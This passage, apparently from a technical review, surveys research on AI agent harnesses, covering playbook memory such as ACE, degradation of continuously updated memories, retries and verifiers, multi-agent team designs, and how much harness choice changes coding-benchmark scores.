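A playbook is meant to improve the agent's skill by storing lessons it can apply to new tasks, whereas the methods so far mostly preserve information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a playbook system called ACE, in which one model plays three roles. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector extracts lessons from the trajectories, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

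On AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, a plain ReAct loop had an average completion score of 42.4%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 46.0%, and GEPA, which optimises instructions, raised it to 46.4%. ACE reached 59.4%. It scored 57.2% even without correct answers to learn from, because the success or failure of the agent's code gave it enough feedback. When ACE learned during the test itself, it scored 56.1%, against 51.9% for an earlier memory system called Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE's headline score of 59.5% in this setting includes a warm-up on training tasks.

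Keeping memory in small, separate entries matters a great deal. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite its whole memory at each update. In one run, a single rewrite shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed incremental updates from ACE, its gain on AppWorld's normal test set fell from 17.0 points to 3.6.

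ACE also depends on good feedback. When it learned during a financial labelling test without seeing correct answers, accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 67.3%. Distilled lessons aren't always better than the examples they came from. In a text-classification comparison in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), ACE scored 40.9% with 50,800 tokens of added context, while pasting all the labelled examples into the prompt scored 40.8% with 12,300.

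*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to lessons over many updates. The first test used 19 visual puzzles from a version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then updated its lessons after each puzzle, having been given the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the same 19. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it solved all 19. Over ten repetitions with a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

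To find the cause, the researchers varied how GPT-5.4 could update its memory:

| Update rule | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original trajectories | 76.6% |

Rewriting did the most damage, but even the best way of writing lessons was worse than keeping the originals. The same was true in the text game ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4 mini scored 54% without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with all the past trajectories in its prompt. Trajectories accumulate, though, so eventually they won't all fit in the prompt.

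Stronger models with full control of their memory showed the same rise and fall. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score.

### How wrong notes persist

Some notes are wrong from the start. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy was stored as a statement that she was already building it. Other notes are too general. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a stored shopping procedure that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that one entry raised the agent's success rate. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can also reinforce itself by shaping later runs, from which the model may derive the same rule again.

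Later updates often fail to remove an error from an agent's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this by planting wrong values in memory, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the false record in 97% of its wrong answers. Planted errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a strong reason to keep the original material alongside any notes.

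*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 naturally occurring failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model acting as judge traced 52% to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often because the item itself was wrong. The other 48% had no visible link to memory and may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper proposes linking each lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent can check the evidence before relying on the lesson.

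A note that was correct when written can become outdated. In tests with six models, *Experience Rot* (2026) found that outdated experience lost much of the benefit of valid experience, whether the harness kept it in the conversation, a memory file, a retrieval store or a reusable script. Agents that had used a tool more often also relied more on what they remembered about it.

### What larger windows change

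A million-token window would hold the entire 600,000-token run from the example without clearing or compaction. But the harness sends the whole history at every call, so over 200 steps the model would read about 60 million input tokens, compared with about 17 million under the compaction policy. Providers charge less for text cached from an earlier call, which narrows the difference in cost. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, caching cut the cost of input by 82.6%. Even with a larger window, the harness would have to save information and load it again for use in the next session. The research questions above also came with up to 11 million tokens of documents, too many to fit in a million-token window.

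When the history fits in the context window, a strong model may have little use for a memory system that extracts facts in advance. Peng tested seven methods on one conversation of 419 turns, using 152 questions and running each combination of method and model once. The table shows three of the seven, including Pi, an open-source coding agent, which searched a file containing the conversation.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
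|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% |

Mem0 helped only the weakest model. With Opus 5.5, Pi's lead came mostly from photo captions that the other two methods in the table didn't receive. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos, Pi answered only one more correctly than Opus did with the whole conversation in its prompt. But searching cost $6.95 for all the questions, while rereading the whole conversation cost $17.84. Mem0 cost $25.88 before answering any questions, and with Opus 5.5 it would become cheaper than rereading only after 596 questions about the same history.

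## When do plans, subagents and repeated attempts help?

Memory lets an agent take more steps, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then finishes the task with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Now suppose the harness checks each step, catches half of the errors and allows one retry. Assume that the check never rejects correct work and that a retry also succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

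$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.974,$$

and the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time.

These assumptions are generous, since a model that got a step wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If a retry succeeds only 57% of the time, as SWE-agent's edits do after one failure, the whole task succeeds 70% of the time. Even unlimited retries that each succeed 95% of the time would give only 77%, because errors the check misses never trigger a retry. If the check caught every error, a single retry at the same 95% would give 98%.

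Checking every step can also waste money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small trained verifier that picks the steps worth checking, samples alternative actions there and ranks them. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent's model, the verifier checked 3.43% of steps and raised the share of solved tasks from 75.47% to 77.20%, while increasing the cost by 9%. Checking all steps cost much more and brought no consistent gain.

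### Many attempts, one submission

A harness can also repeat the whole task and use a test suite, a majority vote or a model acting as judge to choose which result to submit. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each bug in SWE-bench Lite. The share of bugs solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. But a programmer with a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's tests to pick out a successful attempt. The same caution applies to *MolmoWeb* (2026), in which four runs of a web agent gave a success rate over 20 points higher than one run, but the judge that graded the runs also picked the best one.

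Coverage can be much higher than the actual success rate. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The success rate with their selection methods, majority voting and a trained scoring model, rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a rare correct answer, because it picks the most common one.

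Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this limit. Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability $p$. A verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the harness submits a random accepted attempt. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and it is accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

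$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. More attempts can't raise it, so it is the ceiling on success. With $p = 30\%$, $\tau = 90\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the ceiling is 79%, and ten attempts give 97% coverage but only 78% success. For a harder task with $p = 5\%$, the ceiling falls to 32%, although coverage after 100 attempts is over 99%. The same kind of ceiling limited success with unlimited retries in the ten-step example.

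Iyengar's data show two further problems. Attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Different judges also make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority of nine changed the success rate there by at most 0.3 points, though it helped by up to 4.8 points on GPQA, a science test. A verifier can even do harm when there is only one attempt. Filtering single runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good patches and the harness had nothing to submit in their place.

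Imperfect checks make it especially hard to replace a strong model with a weak one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry short programming problems until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. If submitting a wrong program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Iyengar adds that a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, with 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passing the ordinary tests, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. Both results can hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

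The method of selecting among attempts affects results even when the attempts are identical. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples in the problem statement raised this to 453. Much of the difference came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have made 61 more submissions correct, and it would take only a line or two of harness code, with no improvement in the models' judgement.

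### Plans for actions that can't be undone

A harness can discard a bad patch, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In those cases, it can compare plans before the agent acts. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this on 160 AppWorld tasks by having a model draft two or four plans, select one and carry out only that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 48.7% of the tasks without planning, 51.2% with two plans and 50.6% with four, a gain of only three or four tasks. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 9.4% to 1.9% with planning, but 117 of its 160 runs broke down during the procedure, so its score mostly reflects trouble with the format. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92.5% in one ordinary run, far more than either of the cheaper models solved with planning.

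Simulating the actions has worked better. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts the result of every action, so the agent can simulate a whole run without acting on the real system. The harness scores the predicted outcomes and executes only the best run. As the number of simulated runs rose from one to sixteen, GPT-5.4's success rate in the real environment rose from 52% to 79% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and from 52% to 65% on AppWorld.

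Most coding harnesses plan more simply, with a to-do list that the model updates during the run. The list's effect is easiest to judge by comparing it with the effects of other components.

### Which components help?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and added one component at a time. They call the result NanoHarness. Their test was ProgramBench, whose 200 tasks each require an agent to rebuild a program from scratch. The agent can run the original to see how it behaves. The components were:

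- Structured tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
- A to-do list of at most ten items, with only one in progress. The harness keeps it in the prompt and reminds the model if it goes several rounds without an update.
- Skills, which are written guides to jobs such as diagnosing a failed build. The prompt lists them briefly, and the model loads one when needed.
- Context compression, which moves large tool outputs to files, trims old messages and writes a summary if the prompt is still too long.
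- General subagents for the usual stages of a software project: requirements, design, coding, testing and repair.
- Task-specific subagents that study the original program's behaviour, compare the two programs' outputs and review the submission.

Both kinds of subagent work on the same files as the main agent and return a structured report. Neither can create its own subagents. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the result for Qwen3.7-Max, then DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

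| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Score change (points) | Tool calls | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tools | +4.57 / +3.54 | +16% / +12% | +8% / +19% |
| To-do list | Small gains | 0% / +1% | +21% / +4% |
| Skills | Gains, larger for DeepSeek | +5% / −1% | +13% / +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 / −3.85 | −40% / −69% | −54% / −77% |
| General subagents | Losses | +51% / +83% | +10% / +52% |
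| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 / +4.46 | +116% / +73% | +7% / −10% |
| All components | +7.37 / +6.21 | +131% / +84% | +16% / +7% |

The baseline scores were 42.88 for Qwen and 45.14 for DeepSeek. With all the components, NanoHarness reached 50.25 and 51.35, within about two points of Claude Code's 52.33 and 52.76.

Delegation helped only when the subagents' roles fitted the task. Both kinds of subagent made many more tool calls. But the main question in ProgramBench is what the original program does, and a subagent for "architecture design" adds a handover without answering it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the general subagents' reports didn't match the detailed requirements of the tasks.

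They attribute the damage from compression to lost requirements and debugging information. The agent also stopped much earlier with compression, after 62 steps rather than 104 in the Qwen runs. Replacing large tool outputs with short previews may have done more harm than summarizing, because the baseline averaged only about 38,000 prompt tokens per step with Qwen, far below the 350,000-token budget set for compression.

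If the effects of structured tools and task-specific subagents were independent, the two together would raise Qwen's score by more than ten points, but the full harness raised it by 7.37. The full harness also includes the two components that lowered the score on their own. Hu and colleagues did not test it without them, so a smaller harness might have scored higher. This result comes from one benchmark, and in their other experiments the value of a fuller harness depended on the model and the task.

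### Too much and too little probing

Hu and colleagues read low-scoring trajectories from the minimal harness to see why some runs failed. They found two opposite patterns in how agents probed the original program (ran it to observe its behaviour). Some agents probed so many fine details that they used up their budget before covering the main functions, then finished in a hurry. Others made 20 probes or fewer, assumed they understood the program, and tested their own version with only a few simple inputs.

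One task was to rebuild jq, a tool for processing structured data. The agent made 133 probes and passed 24.7% of the tests in the minimal harness, compared with 43 probes and 68.2% in NanoHarness. When rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program, the agent made more probes in NanoHarness than in the minimal harness (45 compared with 3), and its pass rate again rose, from 61.7% to 75.2%.

These are two selected cases, but the distribution of probe counts for Qwen3.7-Max is consistent with them, since task-specific subagents made both very low and very high counts rarer. This would also explain why a to-do list did so little, because an item such as "explore the program" doesn't specify how much exploration is enough.

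### One agent or several?

Subagents are one way to organise several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. Independent agents work alone, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

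| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Bug repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
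| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Teams did best when a task split into parts that agents could work on at the same time. For a question about a company, one agent can read the news while another reads regulatory filings and a third studies operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and used much of their budget on messages.

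Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the threshold is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the correlation between results from the same benchmark. The rule also ignores how a team is organised. On the command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded well below 45% of the time, yet centralised teams did much worse than it did.

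Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer-service conversations. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. Across 12 combinations of model and service domain, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than a single agent. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, it lost 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

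Part of this failure comes from a flaw in how the team was built. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of its write orders exactly as issued. Showing the orchestrator those descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their result is weak evidence against well-built teams, but it shows how easily information gets lost when one agent plans and another acts.

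### Repeating small teams

Teams and repeated attempts can also work together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 12 hours on 12 tasks, such as speeding up graphics-card code or writing formal proofs. A program scored each solution, so picking the best one was easy. They compared the best of 100 lone agents with the best of ten teams of ten, using Qwen3.8-27B for both. Team members shared a forum for notes and had no manager. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. On four tasks they also ran a single team of 100, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

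A simple model explains why. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ attempts has an expected score of $\mu + \sigma a_N$, where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying nodes in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are

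$$52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 \approx 81.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 \approx 92.1.$$

The lone agents gain more from repetition, but not enough to make up for their lower average. A single large team gains nothing from repetition, because it produces only one result to choose from. The formula predicted a 12.7% advantage for the small teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. Across all 12 tasks, the formula predicted the wrong winner on three, mostly where scores were far from normally distributed.

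Adding a manager to assign work made the teams worse, although a central orchestrator had been the best design for financial analysis. A likely reason is that a financial question has obvious parts to assign, while nobody knows in advance which approach to an optimisation problem will succeed.

Giving each agent more time helped much less than adding agents. On the network task, doubling a lone agent's run from six to 12 hours raised its average from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) likewise finds that coding agents gain about as much from a longer run as from independent attempts, and that larger budgets favour more parallel sessions.

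At equal cost, teams of the small Qwen model beat GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's scores were high but varied little from run to run, so running it again added little, while the best score among the Qwen teams kept rising with more attempts.

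## How much of an agent's score comes from its harness?

Most teams choose a finished harness, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, rather than assembling their own. Researchers who keep the model fixed and swap the whole harness disagree about how much the choice matters. In some comparisons the harness affects the score more than the choice of model does, and in others it makes no measurable difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the harnesses, models and tasks they compared.

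### Two models in two harnesses

*Finding the Right Fit* covers 66 combinations: five models in four harnesses, plus Codex with a GPT model and Claude Code with a Claude model, each on three benchmarks. The table shows four of the results, for 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. OpenHands is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies, and Pi is a minimal harness with four tools.

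| Tasks solved, of 63 | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57.14%) | 19 (30.16%) | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49.21%) | 38 (60.32%) | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

The number of tasks that model $m$ solves in harness $h$ splits into four parts:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}.$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 31 tasks. The model effect $\alpha$ comes from the row averages, where GPT leads by 7 tasks, or 11.1 points. The harness effect $\beta$ comes from the column averages, where OpenHands leads by 5 tasks, or 7.9 points. If those were the only effects, moving from OpenHands to Pi would lower each model's score by 5 tasks, but Claude lost 17 and GPT gained 7. The interaction $\gamma$ accounts for the rest and is the largest of the three effects here. Claude's score in OpenHands is the sum $31 - 3.5 + 2.5 + 6 = 36$.

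OpenHands scores 27 points higher than Pi with Claude but 11 points lower with GPT, so the average harness effect doesn't describe either model.

Each combination ran only once. Those two changes differ by 38 points, with a standard error of about 12 points if the tasks are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though this was the most striking contrast in the paper. The reversed ranking is less certain, because Claude led by only five tasks in OpenHands and GPT led in all three of the other harnesses. A cautious reading is that GPT is far better than Claude in Pi and roughly equal to it in OpenHands.

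The shares below come from applying the same arithmetic to the paper's published scores for all 20 combinations of the five models and four harnesses. The interaction share also includes chance variation because there were no repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Gap between best and worst model | Gap between best and worst harness | Share of variation: model / harness / interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 47.2 points | 6.7 points | 88% / 2% / 10% |
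| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 7.1 points | 6.4 points | 33% / 30% / 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 8.6 points | 8.2 points | 33% / 36% / 31% |

The average gap between harnesses is similar on all three benchmarks, but harnesses account for anywhere from 2% to 36% of the variation in scores because the gap between models varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 7% and GPT-6 Astra 54%, while all five models scored similarly on the other two benchmarks. The percentage of performance attributed to the harness therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

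### What makes a model fit a harness

Pi's shell has no default time limit, and a hung command blocked the agent in 34 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which gave it some protection. Kimi K3 set no limit in a task that involved moving text in an image. Its image-editing command never returned, and the run ended after 40 minutes with nothing to submit. In openJiuwen, an agent framework with a 300-second limit, the same mistake produced a timeout message, and Kimi diagnosed the problem and finished the task in 11 minutes.

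OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit request without the text to be written. Kimi avoided that error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. Kimi's score on each of the three benchmarks was highest with openJiuwen.

A few default settings can therefore produce a large harness effect. This is encouraging for a team with a poor score, because adding a time limit is much easier than building a new harness. It also means the result may change with the next release of the harness or the model.

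### Weak baselines and specialised harnesses

The strongest evidence that harnesses affect scores comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs the same models in different harnesses on tests of coding, web research, customer service and science. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models. Most comparisons were between a harness written for one benchmark and HAL's generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python.

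A regression on the benchmark and the logarithm of cost explained about half of the variation in accuracy (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. This result is about performance at a given cost. If a model scores higher only because it costs more to run, the regression attributes the gain to cost rather than to the model. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the harness contributes more to the raw score.

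In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with roughly two years of falling prices for AI models. But their charts show the lowest cost of reaching each accuracy with each harness, so the two harnesses may be running different models. They acknowledge that the comparison also depends on the generalist baseline. A specialised harness may also do well only on the benchmark its developers wrote it for.

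Model rankings on HAL often changed with the harness too. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a pair of models kept the same order only 58% of the time when the harness changed, close to the 50% expected by chance. A specialised harness for data-driven science consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate, whereas the one for GAIA helped some models and hurt others.

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 pairs of results, each for the same model in two different harnesses, mostly from HAL, and finds a median gap of 15.6 points. The largest gap was on a coding test, where o4-mini scored 6% in the generalist harness and 54% in SWE-agent, so the generalist harness suited that test very badly. The median also probably overstates the typical difference. Donahue ignored the direction of each gap, so even random variation adds to it, and for some benchmarks he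 compared each model's highest-scoring system with its lowest.

Some baselines are close to broken. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which replacing the minimal software that connected a harness to the benchmark with a complete version raised the harness's score from 19.1% to 73.4%.

Developers can also fit a harness to a public benchmark. Lee and colleagues searched for a better harness for Terminal-Bench 2 and measured the result on the same 89 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4%, compared with 58.0% for Claude Code on the public leaderboard. They checked the harness for hints about particular tasks, and its main addition, a list of the installed software in the first prompt, would be useful on other tasks. But the 18-point gap is a poor guide to performance on new tasks, because their harness was tuned on the test while Claude Code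 was built for everyday use.

### Comparing a swap with a rerun

An agent's score usually changes when it is rerun, so a gap between harnesses means little unless researchers also know how large that change is. To measure both, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human programmers had checked.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. Total scores changed less because the flips partly cancelled out. There was also no sign that each harness was consistently better at certain tasks. In the 12 cases where two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs, the same harness passed both times in 5, and the other harness passed the second time in 7.

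Four of the models also ran on a larger set of 445 tasks. Averaged over those models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and offers only a shell.

Some pairings were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, likely because it doesn't continue a response that has reached the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the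 larger set.

These results also show that a reliable comparison needs many tasks. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while with 445 they would detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five. Even with 445 tasks, the result of a single run can be misleading. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

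The small differences here and the large ones in *Finding the Right Fit* can both be real. Liu and Han's main test is Python bug repair, which model developers have practised for years. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above 93% in every harness on the larger set, so a better harness could add little to its score. Terminal-Bench 4 is harder and more varied, and its runs can last up to eight hours, so an agent has more chances to encounter a bad default.

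### Similar scores, different token use

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap, four tasks between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. This gap may come from a 40-turn cap that ended eight of Goose's runs with MiniMax and did not apply to OpenCode.

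Token use differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million, a 40-fold difference between the lowest and highest. These figures include tokens from failed attempts.

Part of this difference probably comes from how tokens were counted. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low, since every call includes the instructions and the run's history. Goose reports only a single total, while the figures for the other two harnesses explicitly include cached text. Vats and Golev list token accounting as a possible cause. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose tokens they counted the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

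Costs are more useful to compare because they reflect the discount for cached text. Liu and Han priced each model's tokens at one set of rates. The most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison of popular coding harnesses, reported costs of $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task. The choice of harness therefore probably changes costs by a factor of 1 to 4, rather than 40.

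A harness with shorter prompts doesn't always use fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, because it took an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

### Does a model do best in its developer's harness?

The evidence is mixed on whether native harnesses have an advantage over third-party ones. They ought to have one, because a developer can adjust its harness to its own models and train the models to use it. The table compares the two kinds of harness. In the rows from *Finding the Right Fit*, the third-party harness is the best of the four the paper tested.

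| Source | Model and benchmark | Native harness | Third-party harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Right Fit* | Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9% | 65.4% (openJiuwen) |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3% | 53.1% (OpenHands) |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2% | 57.1% (OpenHands) |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7% | 66.4% (openJiuwen) |
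| *Finding the Right Fit* | GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3% | 58.5% (Pi) |
| *Finding the Right Fit* | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6% | 60.3% (Pi) |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-bench Verified (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.4% (OpenCode) |
| Donahue | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 77.8% | 42.2% (CORE-Agent) |

Picking the best of four third-party harnesses raises the third-party score somewhat through luck, so Codex's small deficits don't show that it is worse for GPT. The one very large native advantage is Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent, a harness that dates from the time of GPT-4o. That lead may be due as much to CORE-Agent's age as to the fit between Claude and Claude Code.

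In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether models do better in their own developers' harnesses. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's own simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe harness. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

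To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better but isn't statistically significant. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate.

These products may have shown no advantage partly because the companies built them for work with a person. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also used the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might handle Codex much better. METR doubts that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial.

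### When the computer changes the score

Limits on memory and processing power can change an agent's score even if the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model in one harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts. That difference is about as large as the average gap between the best and worst harness in *Finding the Right Fit*.

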